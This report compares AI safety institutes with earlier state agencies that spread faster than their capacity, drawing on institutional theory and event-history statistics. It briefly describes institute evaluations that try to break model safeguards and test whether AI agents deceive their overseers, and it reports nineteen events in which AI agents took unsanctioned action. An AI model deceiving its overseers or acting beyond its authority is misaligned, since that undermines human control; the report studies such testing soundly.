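# State agencies that spread faster than their capacity, as precedents for AI safety institutes

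## AI safety institutes and the agencies they are compared with

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks. The first two date from November 2023, when the United Kingdom launched its institute and the United States announced its own. Less than a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it, and more have followed. Some of these institutes employ large technical teams, while others had little more than a name when they began.

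Environment ministries, national human rights institutions, data protection authorities and competition agencies each spread from a handful of countries to most of the world within a few decades. Many of them opened before they had the staff, money or powers to do their work. Their later history is evidence of what may happen to AI safety institutes, though the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the institutes resemble these earlier agencies.

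### What an AI safety institute does

Most of an AI safety institute's work is evaluation. Testers give a model tasks related to a particular danger and record how far it gets. They may ask it for help with a biological weapon, try to break the safeguards its developer built in, or let it act on a computer by itself to see whether it deceives the people in charge. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control as the first four areas to test. In July 2026 the UK institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

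Besides testing, the institutes do other work, which Araujo and colleagues sort into research, standards and cooperation. Cooperation means linking governments, companies and outside scientists. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find that each is a technical body inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

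The lack of powers was deliberate. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute therefore cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a deployment, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The European Union's AI Office is the exception, since it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as representing the EU among the institutes. The Brussels think tank CFG doubts that the office belongs among them, arguing in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the European Commission gave it safety-institute duties after designing it for another purpose.

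### How the model spread

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and then made permanent. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to the technology secretary's update to a House of Lords committee chair (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

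The American announcement came at the same summit, on 1 November. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and promised that it would work with "similar institutes in ally and partner nations", though only one existed at the time. The American institute had no law of its own, and *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that large AI companies wrote to Congress in July and again in October 2024 to ask for one.

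Japan founded its institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre it already had. On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met at the follow-up AI Seoul Summit and agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In this short, loosely worded text, the signatories commended the creation or expansion of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes" that do research, testing "and/or" guidance. They listed things that cooperation "may include" and declared a shared ambition to form an international network, but set no minimum for staff, budget or powers. In CFG's reading, each government could decide what its institute should do.

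The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not join. Just before the meeting, CSIS took the presence of France, Kenya and Australia as a hint that institutes there were "still to come", so some governments joined the network before they had an institute.

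In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still had the same ten members in 2026, when they completed their first joint guidance on how to run evaluations, as the British institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Four older kinds of agency

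**Environment ministries** write and administer rules on pollution, waste, water and nature, or at least coordinate the departments that do. The early ones date from around 1970, when the United States created its Environmental Protection Agency and Britain a Department of the Environment. France followed in 1971 with a ministry whose capabilities were mainly "leadership and incentive", according to the French policy institute IDDRI. The Stockholm Conference on the Human Environment, which drew delegates from 113 countries in June 1972, made such bodies a worldwide expectation. Under Principle 17 of its declaration, states must entrust "appropriate national institutions" with planning, managing or controlling their environmental resources (United Nations, 1972). The delegates did not specify what makes an institution appropriate, but they agreed in Principle 12 that developing countries should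 get technical and financial help on request.

**National human rights institutions** (NHRIs) are commissions or ombudsmen that a state sets up to promote and protect human rights. They investigate abuses, advise on laws and, in many countries, hear complaints. France had a consultative commission as early as 1947, but NHRIs remained rare for decades. Goodman and Pegram report in *Human Rights, State Compliance, and Social Change* that the number of NHRIs grew about fifteen-fold from 1990 to around 2010, when counts ranged from 120 to 178. The Paris Principles, a standard that existing institutions drafted in 1991 and the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993, spurred this growth. An international committee of NHRIs reviews each institution against the standard and grants or withholds accreditation. Goodman and Pegram report that France and Malaysia apparently revised their institutions to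 avoid losing their accredited standing. They also relay a criticism that the drafters, meeting in Paris, weakened the standard so that weaker European bodies, particularly the French one, would pass.

**Data protection authorities** (DPAs) supervise privacy law. They take complaints, inspect how companies and public offices handle personal data, and in many countries can order changes or impose fines. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970 and appointed a commissioner to oversee it, and Sweden set up the first national authority in 1973. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the model by requiring every member state to have an independent supervisory authority and restricting transfers of personal data to outside countries whose protection was not "adequate". The restriction gave governments outside Europe a commercial reason to found an authority,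 regardless of what their citizens thought about privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, kept both rules.

**Competition agencies** break up price-fixing cartels, review mergers and stop dominant firms from shutting out rivals. The United States passed its main antitrust law in 1890 and created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. Most other countries waited until the 1990s, and many acted with outside encouragement. The EU wrote competition rules into its agreements with countries that hoped to join or trade with it, and lenders sometimes included a competition law in the terms of a rescue loan. Indonesia's 1999 law followed commitments to the International Monetary Fund during the Asian financial crisis. No global treaty supports these agencies. Members of the World Trade Organization dropped their talks on competition rules in 2004, and participation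 in the agencies' main forum, the International Competition Network, is voluntary.

The pressure to found these agencies differed a good deal across the four cases. A country without a data protection authority could lose business, and one that refused a lender's terms could lose a loan. Countries faced no comparable loss after the Stockholm summit, which makes it the closest match to Seoul. Both summits praised or called for national institutions, and a government that founded one in name only ran no obvious risk.

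### Label and capacity

All of this concerns when and why agencies are founded, which is easy to observe because a founding leaves a dated law, decree or press release. In this report, an agency's *label* is its legal or announced existence, with a name, a mandate and a founding date. The wording of the name matters little. Araujo and colleagues defend counting differently named bodies as AI safety institutes by pointing out that Brazil has a Ministry of the Environment and Climate Change, the United States an Environmental Protection Agency and France a Ministry for the Ecological Transition.

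*Capacity* is whatever lets the agency do the work that the label promises. It has four parts that an agency needs, and a fifth that outsiders can use to check on the rest:

- **Skilled staff**: people who can do the agency's particular work, whether that is measuring river pollution or running tests on a language model. Total headcount can mislead here.
- **Money**: above all, money that the agency controls and can count on next year.
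- **Legal powers**: the right to demand information, enter premises, issue orders or impose penalties.
- **Access** to what the agency must examine. For a human rights commission that means prisons; for an AI safety institute, models before their release.
- **Published work**: reports, decisions, test results. Strictly speaking this is a product of capacity. It earns its place because staff lists and budgets are often secret or padded, and a body that has published nothing in five years probably lacks something.

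Two agencies with the same label can have little else in common. In a hypothetical example, two countries, Altavia and Beronia, each announce a National AI Safety Institute on the same day in 2025, with the same one-sentence mandate to test advanced AI models and advise the government on their risks.

| | Altavia's institute | Beronia's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | 80 people, 50 of whom can build and run model tests | A director and two officials on loan from the trade ministry |
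| Money | Its own budget line, fixed for five years | A share of the ministry's events budget |
| Legal powers | Can demand safety records from developers | Can invite developers to a meeting |
| Access | Tests new models weeks before release | Uses the public version, like any customer |
| Published work | Twelve evaluations, with methods others can repeat | One strategy paper |

A dataset of founding dates and a list of network members both record the two as identical, and Beronia's minister can truthfully tell a summit that the country has an AI safety institute.

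Agencies are usually stronger in some parts than in others, and one missing part can hold back the rest. Britain's institute has skilled people and money, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access to models because no law obliges them to share. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The institute's staff and budget had not changed during that time. Weak powers are also the norm elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that govern AI without hosting a frontier developer, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

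Some recent work on AI governance already distinguishes between having an AI safety institute and having the capacity to do its work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national performance, has separate items for whether a national AI safety research body or programme exists, whether it has dedicated funding, and whether the state has released a risk report since 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) codes what each member of the international network did in three joint testing exercises, including who designed the tests and who ran models. This gives 29 records (ten members in three exercises, less one absence by the United States). All 29 records are for network members, so membership can't explain the differences between them.

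### Reasoning from past agencies to new ones

Anyone who wants to know whether a new restaurant will last five years can study the menu, or can ask how many of the restaurants that opened in the same town lasted that long. The second method uses a *reference class*, a set of past cases taken as a guide to a new one. The share of the class in which a given outcome occurred is its *base rate*:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{cases in the class with the outcome}}{\text{all cases in the class}}$$

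Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 countries founded the same kind of agency and that 24 of the agencies were still empty ten years later. The base rate for staying empty is 40 percent, which is a sensible first guess for a new agency of that kind. If 20 of the 60 countries were rich and only 3 of their agencies stayed empty, the guess for a rich country drops to 15 percent. Both figures are correct, but the forecaster still has to decide which class the new case belongs to, and much of the disagreement in this sort of reasoning is about that choice.

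Comparing AI safety institutes with a reference class of agencies guards against picking a flattering precedent, because the class has to include forgotten agencies as well as successful ones. CSIS, by contrast, likened the institutes to a single agency, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose crash tests and star ratings became an industry standard. That agency was chosen because it succeeded, and it can also set binding standards and order recalls.

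There are decent reasons to think that the history of older agencies is somewhat informative about AI safety institutes. Environment ministries and AI safety institutes can both be announced at almost no cost, but their technical staff must be paid every year. A new agency must win its budget from a finance ministry with other priorities, and get information from organisations that may prefer to keep it. The international attention that helps create the agency also tends to fade. These problems don't depend on what the agency examines, but some others do. AI safety institutes have to compete for recruits with the richest companies in the world, and the thing they measure changes every few months. Few environmental inspectors faced either problem.

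Three outcomes are worth counting in each class. An agency may *stay a label*, keeping its name and mandate but lacking the capacity to do the work. It may *gain capacity* and do what its founders announced, perhaps many years late. Or its government may *abolish it or hollow it out*. A hollowed-out agency still exists legally but has lost staff, money, powers or access. A change of name alone does not count as any of these outcomes. For an agency that opened with real capacity, as the British institute did, the question is whether it keeps that capacity.

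An agency can also go through several of these conditions in turn, so a count of agencies in each condition makes sense only if it states their age. The oldest AI safety institutes are three years old, while many environment ministries have existed for half a century. An agency that seemed to exist in name only in its third year may have looked quite different in its twentieth.

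## Theories of why states found agencies they cannot staff

A government's reason for founding an agency should affect what happens to the agency afterward. If a minister opens a competition office because a lender asked for one, the office will probably get about as many staff as the lender checks for. If voters wanted the office after a price-fixing scandal, some of them may keep wanting results. Social scientists have proposed at least half a dozen such reasons. They are hard to tell apart at the founding, because each leads to a law and a new agency, but they imply quite different things about the agency's next twenty years.

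### Structure as ceremony

The oldest of these theories covers all organisations, including hospitals and firms as well as ministries. Scholars in the 1970s mostly assumed that formal structure (departments, job titles, written policies) exists because it helps people coordinate complicated work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) pointed out that researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding rules that people broke and decisions that nobody carried out. If formal structure didn't coordinate the work, scholars needed another explanation for why it was so common.

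Meyer and Rowan's explanation is legitimacy. People in modern societies share beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, and hold them without checking whether those contents do any good. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs "myths", though a myth in this sense may well be true. For example, a company with no safety department looks negligent to insurers and courts, whatever its accident record. "Affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services", they write, and organisations that do this get loans, donations and staff commitment more easily.

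The structure that wins an organisation approval is often a bad fit for its work, but an organisation that refused the structure, or admitted that it was for show, would lose support. Managers therefore keep the structure and let the actual work diverge from it, which is called *decoupling*. Decoupling lasts only if nobody examines the work closely, so managers set vague goals, leave the work to professionals and collect little data on results. Hospitals, for example, track how many patients they treat more closely than how many they cure. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees mostly accept credentials at face value, because an inspection might embarrass everyone involved.

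Three expectations about state agencies follow. Agencies that lack capacity should survive, because their funding depends on approval, which doesn't depend on results. They should resist evaluation, and agencies with identical organisation charts should do very different amounts of work. Meyer and Rowan also expect more decoupling where output is hard to judge. The output of a human rights commission, like that of a school, is harder to judge than a car is.

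They took no position on whether this does harm overall. Even when an agency begins as ceremony, staff who believe in the façade often try to make the agency work.

### From global model to national copy

Twenty years later Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, applied the argument to whole countries. Their version goes by several names, of which *world polity theory* is one. They ask the reader to imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island. Without knowing anything about its customs, one could forecast that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census, economic statistics and a constitution full of rights. The steps from global model to empty agency go roughly like this:

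1. Scientists, professional bodies and international organisations work out a model of what a responsible state does about some problem, and which agency should do it.
2. A government wants other states to accept it as a proper state, so it measures itself against the model. Foreign advisers are glad to help.
3. It copies the cheap parts first. Creating a ministry of education is easier than building schools, and a country that can't manage the ministry can still put the principle in its constitution.
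4. The gap persists. Officials respond to it with another plan, and when people grow cynical about the plan, with a further one.
5. Meanwhile the agency gives work and standing to others. An environment agency creates business for engineering firms and a target for activists, who then press the government to do what it said it would.

States can copy one another with little thought. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education and science body, needed comparable enrolment figures, so they chose to report six years of primary school followed by two three-year stages. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without asking whether it suited them.

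If Meyer and colleagues are right, neither wealth nor the severity of the problem should do much to predict which states adopt an agency first. Their test case is women's enrolment at universities. Theories based on economic need predict that it would rise mainly in developed economies, and theories based on local culture predict that it would rise in Western countries but not in Islamic ones. It rose almost everywhere at about the same time. If agencies spread the same way, the states with the closest ties to international organisations should adopt them first, and adoption should speed up as the model becomes better known. But capacity depends on local resources, so the widest gaps between what an agency is called and the work it does should appear in poor countries.

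### Coercion, competition, learning and demand at home

Institutions also spread through coercion, in which a stronger party attaches a reward or a penalty to adopting them. Indonesia's competition law, which followed its commitments to the International Monetary Fund, is a fairly plain case. Under coercion, the first adopters should be debtors and countries that hope to join an international organization. Their capacity should reach whatever level the stronger party verifies, which may be low. A lender can confirm in an afternoon that a law exists, but would need months to find out whether the cartel investigators are any good. Once the country has repaid the loan or joined the organization, it has less reason to pay those investigators. Continuing pressure is more promising. For example, the European Commission must review, at least every four years, its decisions about which countries'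 data protection is "adequate".

In the competition theory, governments found agencies in response to rivals rather than patrons. A government might found a data protection authority, for example, because a neighbour's call centres are already winning European business. If the theory is right, trade-dependent countries will found agencies earlier than others, soon after their direct rivals do, and will build only as much capacity as foreign customers notice. Rivalry can also keep an agency weak, since a government worried about scaring off investors may like having an authority that rarely fines anyone.

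Governments may also learn from each other's results. A finance minister might see that a foreign competition agency has lowered cement prices and want the same. This is the most hopeful of the mechanisms, because a government that copies an agency to get its results has a reason to copy its staff and powers too. If governments learn this way, adoption should cluster after visible successes, and failures should deter others. But learning from results is slow, and the governments that founded AI safety institutes within a year of the first one can have learned little about whether it worked.

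Finally, the demand for an agency may come from within each country. In that case there may have been no diffusion, only many countries that met the same problem. In *Greening the Globe* (2014), Hironaka calls this view ecological modernization theory, though she doesn't share it. On this view, scientists identify a threat, and citizens who no longer worry about their next meal come to care about it. They vote for politicians who promise action, and a rich state has the technology and the officials to follow through. The theory therefore predicts that rich countries with visible pollution will found environment ministries first, that these ministries will function from early on, and that poor countries will found them late or not at all. The last prediction differs most sharply from those of world polity theory, and founding dates can test it.

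These mechanisms can also operate one after another. A government may found an agency under pressure, and ten years later its own citizens may rely on it.

### Two kinds of decoupling

An agency can miss its purpose even when its staff work hard. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, perhaps faithfully, but the work has little to do with the goal.

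Data protection has examples of both. The Philippines created a National Privacy Commission by law in 2012, but the president appointed no commissioners until 2016, so the commission existed only in law for over three years. In Europe, the 1995 directive required organisations to notify their national authority when they processed personal data, with some exemptions, and the authorities kept registers of the notifications. Legislators dropped this general duty when they replaced the directive, explaining in the new regulation's preamble that the duty had created burdens and had not always improved data protection.

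The people who kept those registers would count as capacity in any survey of staff and budgets, which makes it hard to measure whether an agency still exists only in name. Bromley and Powell expect the problem to grow, because funders, auditors and rating bodies increasingly check that organisations do what they promised. It is much easier to check that inspectors made their visits than that the river is cleaner. Outside scrutiny may therefore lead a weak agency to do more without achieving much.

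### How a weak agency might come to matter

Hironaka tries to explain why case studies in environmental research keep finding feeble treaties and ineffective agencies, while statistical studies find that environmental conditions improve. She thinks many scholars look for the wrong kind of cause. They expect a single law or ministry to lead directly to a single result, which she calls the Smoking Gun model, and they usually find that the direct effect is negligible.

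Her alternative is the Bee Swarm, named for the way many stings can kill when one is only a nuisance. Suppose a ministry with no inspectors publishes a list of polluted rivers. A newspaper prints the list, a campaign group names the tannery upstream, and a foreign shoe company asks the tannery for a certificate. The tannery installs a filter, though none of these actions would have been enough alone and the ministry's part looks trivial. Hironaka adds that such pressures strengthen one another, since a law has more effect where there are campaigners to cite it. As concern for the environment spreads through a society, the pressures begin to push in the same direction. Practice can then change over decades without any decisive reform, and sometimes before the policy changes.

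An agency's weakness in its fifth year would then be almost no evidence about its value. This is limited comfort, partly because the theory is mainly about results in the world and only loosely about capacity. The swarm can clean a river even if the ministry never hires an inspector. The theory is also hard to refute, since Hironaka accepts that usually nobody can list and measure all the mechanisms, and that any one of them may turn out not to matter. Still, a country with plenty of treaties, laws and campaign groups but no improvement after several decades would be evidence against the theory.

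Beth Simmons, a political scientist, gives a more specific account in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Her subject is human rights treaties, which governments often sign without much intention of keeping. She argues that signing a treaty puts the issue on the national legislative agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court, and encourages people to organise by making their demand look legitimate and winnable. She expects the largest effect in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because citizens of a stable democracy have less to gain from the treaty and citizens of a harsh autocracy can't safely use it.

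The same reasoning applies to agencies, since a founding law is a promise on record. In 2013 an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The commissioner declined to investigate, so Schrems went to court. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities must examine such complaints, and struck down the agreement that had allowed the transfers. Schrems had used the authority's own mandate to challenge its inaction, but he needed independent judges and a mandate precise enough for them to apply. A one-sentence mandate to "promote" or "advise" gives a lawyer very little basis for such a challenge.

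### The capability trap

*Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) draws a gloomier conclusion from the same gap between form and work: the copied form can itself stop capability from growing. The paper calls the copying *isomorphic mimicry*, after the harmless species that survive by looking like dangerous ones. An organisation can earn approval through results, or by resembling an organisation that gets results elsewhere. If donors and ministers reward the resemblance, a manager who attempts real improvement takes a risk and gains nothing. *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation*, by the same three scholars, argues that money and legitimacy that arrive without better performance weaken the drive to perform better, which creates the *capability trap*. Meyer and Rowan had described much the same survival mechanism, but had left open whether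 it was harmful.

In 1996, researchers found that 48 percent of rural teachers in a set of Indian states were absent. The national government then spent heavily on school buildings, hiring and teacher training. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was up and many schools were in better repair, but the preliminary figure for absent teachers was still 48 percent.

Pritchett and colleagues describe a second way to fail, *premature load bearing*, in which a government gives a weak agency tasks that would strain a strong one. In a customs office, a low, uniform tariff leaves little to bribe an official about, but a high tariff with many categories and exemptions makes each classification worth money, and a fragile office may reorganise itself around collecting bribes. More training then won't help much, because the problem isn't lack of knowledge. Donors often respond by building a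 separate, well-funded unit for their own project, which works while they pay for it but leaves the rest of the office unchanged.

How long would an escape take? Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, averaged three existing ratings of state capability for 102 developing countries, on a scale where the worst score on record (typically Somalia's) is 0 and the best (typically Singapore's) is 10. They set the threshold for "strong" at 6.5, just above Uruguay. That isn't demanding, since a typical rich country scores about 8, but only eight of the 102 had reached it by 2012. The rest is division:

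$$\text{years to threshold} = \frac{\text{threshold} - \text{current score}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

Seventy of the 102 countries had been losing points since 1996, and if that trend continued they would never reach a score of 6.5. A country at the 90th percentile of improvement gained 0.032 points a year. At that pace, the best of the weak states, with a score of 4, would need about 78 years to reach 6.5.

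Guatemala, which scored 3.43 in 2012, shows how much depends on the assumed pace. No ratings exist from the nineteenth century, so Andrews and colleagues assume that Guatemala started at 2.5, roughly the minimum for a functioning state, when it became independent in 1839. Its average gain from then to 2012 was (3.43 − 2.5) / (2012 − 1839) ≈ 0.0054 points a year.

| Assumed pace for Guatemala | Points per year | Reaches 6.5 in |
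|---|---|---|
| Its own trend since 1996 | −0.051 | never |
| Its average since 1839 | 0.0054 | 2584 |
| The 90th percentile of developing countries | 0.032 | 2108 |

Reaching the level of the median developing country is a more modest target and takes less time. The 2010 paper by Pritchett and colleagues uses an index of government effectiveness on which Afghanistan scored −1.31 and the median developing country −0.467. The twenty fastest improvers gained 0.058 a year. If Afghanistan had matched them, it would have reached the median in (1.31 − 0.467) / 0.058 ≈ 14.5 years. At its own recent pace, it would have needed 80 years. So a state near the bottom can reach the middle in twenty years, but not in five, if it improves about as fast as any country has.

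None of this is meant as a forecast, and the inputs are rough. The scores come largely from subjective ratings, and one of the main sources rescales its scores every year, so a country that improves exactly as fast as the average appears to stand still. A more important limitation when judging a single agency is that the scores describe whole states. India scored only 4.61 and struggles to provide schooling and clean water, yet it put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars, and its Election Commission runs credible elections for the world's largest electorate. An environment ministry that needs honest inspectors in every district is probably limited by the general capability of its state. A body of a hundred specialists in the capital, which is closer to what an AI safety institute is, has a better chance of exceeding it.

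### What each theory predicts

Apart from this arithmetic, none of the theories includes dates, so the entries below for years 5 and 20 are inferred from their arguments. Each entry assumes an agency that opens with a name, a mandate and little else. The agency's condition at year 5 does little to distinguish the theories, because most of them allow for a weak agency at that age. Its response to funding is a better test. If an agency lacks staff only because its country is poor, more money should help it hire, whereas an agency in a capability trap would spend the money without becoming more capable.

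| Theory | Weak agency after 5 years | After 20 years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World polity theory | Survives, with more plans than work | Still exists; the gap is widest in poor countries | Governments often close empty agencies while the global model is still popular |
| Coercion | Has whatever the outside party checks | Shrinks once the pressure ends, holds up if checks continue | Capacity grows just as well after the pressure has gone |
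| Competition | Does enough to reassure trading partners | Follows what those partners demand | Trade-dependent countries have agencies no stronger than others' |
| Learning from results | Is acquiring the staff and powers of a successful model | Works, or has closed because the model failed | Governments copy agencies with poor records, or copy only the form |
| Demand at home | Grows where the country is rich and the problem visible | Strong in rich democracies, weak elsewhere | Rich, badly affected countries keep empty agencies |
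| Accumulation (Hironaka) | No visible effect | Conditions improve, whether or not the agency is stronger | No improvement despite decades of treaties, laws and campaigns |
| Domestic mobilization (Simmons) | Campaigners and lawyers cite its mandate | Stronger where courts are independent and people can organise | Agencies grow equally with and without such courts and groups |
| Capability trap | New plans, training and donor money, little work | Much the same, or worse if its tasks grew harder | Agencies paid for appearances gain capacity as often as those paid for results |

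## Studies of founding dates: what made the agencies spread

Founding dates can show whether agencies appeared first in rich, polluted countries, as the theory of demand at home predicts, or in the countries with the most international ties, as world polity theory predicts. The dates are easy to collect, so sociologists and political scientists have run this test many times since the 1990s. Their results generally suggest that influence from abroad mattered more than need at home, but are much less clear about what kind of influence it was.

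### Event-history analysis

Nearly all the statistical studies here use event-history analysis, which medical researchers call survival analysis. This method can include countries that have not yet founded an agency and may never do so. A plain comparison of founding dates would leave them out, and so lose the most reluctant countries.

Event-history analysis includes countries that have not founded an agency by taking one year at a time. The yearly *hazard* is the share of countries without the agency on 1 January that founded one by 31 December. Countries that found an agency leave the pool, and the others stay in it for the following year.

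A graph of totals can give a misleading impression of the hazard. Suppose 90 countries lack an environment ministry in 1992 and 9 of them create one that year, a hazard of 10 percent. In 2005 only 30 countries lack one, and 3 of them create one. The graph now rises a third as fast because fewer countries remain, but each is as likely to create a ministry as before, so the hazard is still 10 percent.

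To find out what raises the hazard, researchers fit a formula:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{bx}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline hazard in year $t$, $x$ is a characteristic of the country, and $b$ is the strength of its effect, which the researcher estimates from the data. When $x$ goes up by one, the hazard is multiplied by $e^b$, the *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

Take a baseline hazard of 5 percent a year. A country at the baseline has a chance of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 of still being without an agency after ten years, so its chance of founding one is 40 percent. Now suppose that belonging to a certain treaty organisation has $b$ = 0.69, and therefore a hazard ratio of about 2. A member's hazard is 10 percent a year, and its ten-year chance is 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent. (Strictly, the formula is for a continuous rate, but at yearly chances this small the difference is minor.) Doubling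 the hazard didn't double the ten-year chance, and how much it adds depends on the baseline:

| Baseline hazard per year | Ten-year chance, ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 97% |

If the baseline hazard is 1 percent a year, even a country with three times that hazard probably won't found an agency within ten years. At a baseline of 10 percent, an ordinary country probably will. World polity theory is largely about the baseline, which it predicts will rise everywhere as a global model becomes established.

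That claim is hard to test, for a reason visible in the algebra. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the number of international environmental organisations in the world, $w(t)$, drives the founding of ministries. In any given year this number is the same for every country, so:

$$h_0(t)\,e^{bx + g\,w(t)} = \left[h_0(t)\,e^{g\,w(t)}\right]e^{bx}$$

The part in square brackets is just another baseline. If the researcher lets the baseline take any shape, as the Cox model does, the data contain no information about $g$. To estimate $g$, the researcher has to assume a shape for the baseline, such as a flat one. Almost anything that grew over the same decades can then appear to explain the trend, including international organisations, the number of democracies or cheap air travel. I would therefore trust a difference between countries in the same year more than a worldwide trend.

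### Environment ministries

The sociologist John Meyer and four colleagues studied the international side first. *The Structuring of a World Environmental Regime* (1997) traces environmental organisation from 1870 to 1990. Private international associations appeared early, treaties and intergovernmental organisations grew later, and national ministries came last. This order fits poorly with the view that governments created the treaties and international organisations to serve interests they already had. Meyer and his colleagues attribute the growth to the rising authority of science and, after 1945, to a United Nations whose agenda was open to new causes.

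Three of the same scholars then turned to individual countries. Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000), in *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, ran event-history analyses of five things that countries acquired during the century:

- national parks
- chapters of international environmental associations
- memberships in intergovernmental environmental organisations
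- laws that require environmental impact assessments
- environment ministries

They compared a bottom-up explanation, in which environmental damage and affluence lead a country to act, with a top-down one, in which the world comes to see environmental protection as a basic duty of states. The top-down explanation did better for all five. The top-down effect was largest in countries with dense ties to world society and many "receptor sites", bodies such as scientific institutes that pick up ideas from abroad and pass them on. This held when they controlled for damage and affluence.

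Of the five results, those for ministries and assessment laws are better evidence than the two for international memberships or chapters. Researchers in this tradition usually measure a country's ties to world society by its memberships in international organisations, and we would expect a country that joins many of these to join environmental ones too. But a government can create a ministry or pass an assessment law without joining anything.

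The domestic explanation was also at a disadvantage because records of pollution and deforestation are patchy for much of the century, especially in poor countries. Random error in a variable generally makes its effect look smaller than it is. World-society ties come from membership directories, which are fairly accurate, so ties may have predicted founding dates better than damage did partly because they are easier to measure. I doubt this explains all of the difference, because affluence is also fairly easy to measure and it too predicted founding dates less well than ties did.

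*The Diffusion of Environmental Policy Innovations* (Kern, Jörgens and Jänicke, 2001) also argues that similar domestic problems can't explain why countries set up similar agencies. It notes that every member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, had set up a separate environmental body since the late 1960s. New Zealand and Australia did so although their environmental problems differ markedly from those of the crowded Netherlands.

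But Kern and her co-authors put more weight on imitation than on a global blueprint. In their account, a few front-runner countries try something and others copy it, with international organisations helping to spread the idea. Front-runners have a commercial reason to go first, because stricter rules at home create a market for cleaner technology that their companies can later sell abroad. The United States, Germany and Japan, the biggest exporters of environmental technology, each had the most progressive environmental policies at some point.

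Under both accounts, ministries should spread quickly to countries with different problems, so it is hard to tell the accounts apart using founding dates. Comparing ministries with other policies is more informative. Kern and colleagues count more than 30 countries that had introduced an ecolabel (an official mark for greener products) since the end of the 1980s, and report that about 80 percent of industrial countries adopted an environmental plan or sustainability strategy within a decade. But only a handful of countries, mostly in northern Europe, had taxed carbon emissions by 2000. Carbon taxes had respectable pioneers and plenty of international support, but it was also clear who would have to pay them. In this respect a new ministry is more like a plan than a tax, at least until it starts enforcing something.

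### When outside influence meets domestic change

Many countries with similar international ties founded environmental ministries at different times, so international influence was not enough by itself. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, propose that domestic conditions determine how sensitive a government is to influence from abroad. They studied ministries from 1960 to 2009 and found that governments had strong incentives to establish one when their country was becoming a democracy while environmental problems were prominent internationally.

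This is an interaction effect, in which the hazard ratio for one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline hazard is 5 percent a year, and that a democratic transition multiplies it by 1.2 when international attention to the environment is low and by 3 when it is high. Over a three-year transition, the chance of a new ministry would be 17 percent in the first case and 39 percent in the second, compared with 14 percent for a country with no transition. An analysis that left out international attention would average the two cases, giving an estimate too high for the first and too low for the second.

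Aklin and Urpelainen name foreign pressure, outside support for building capacity, and learning as possible reasons for the pattern. A more mundane possibility is that new regimes reorganise their cabinets anyway, and a cabinet designed in 1992 was likely to include whatever ministries were popular at the time.

Money probably mattered too. According to AidData's *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid* (2010), a commentary from a research group that tracks foreign aid, an earlier version of Aklin and Urpelainen's study used yearly flows of environmental aid to measure international attention. Both democratisation and higher aid, averaged over three years, made a new ministry more likely. Because aid is also money that governments could receive, the finding supports the theory that they created ministries for rewards about as well as the theory that they were following global norms.

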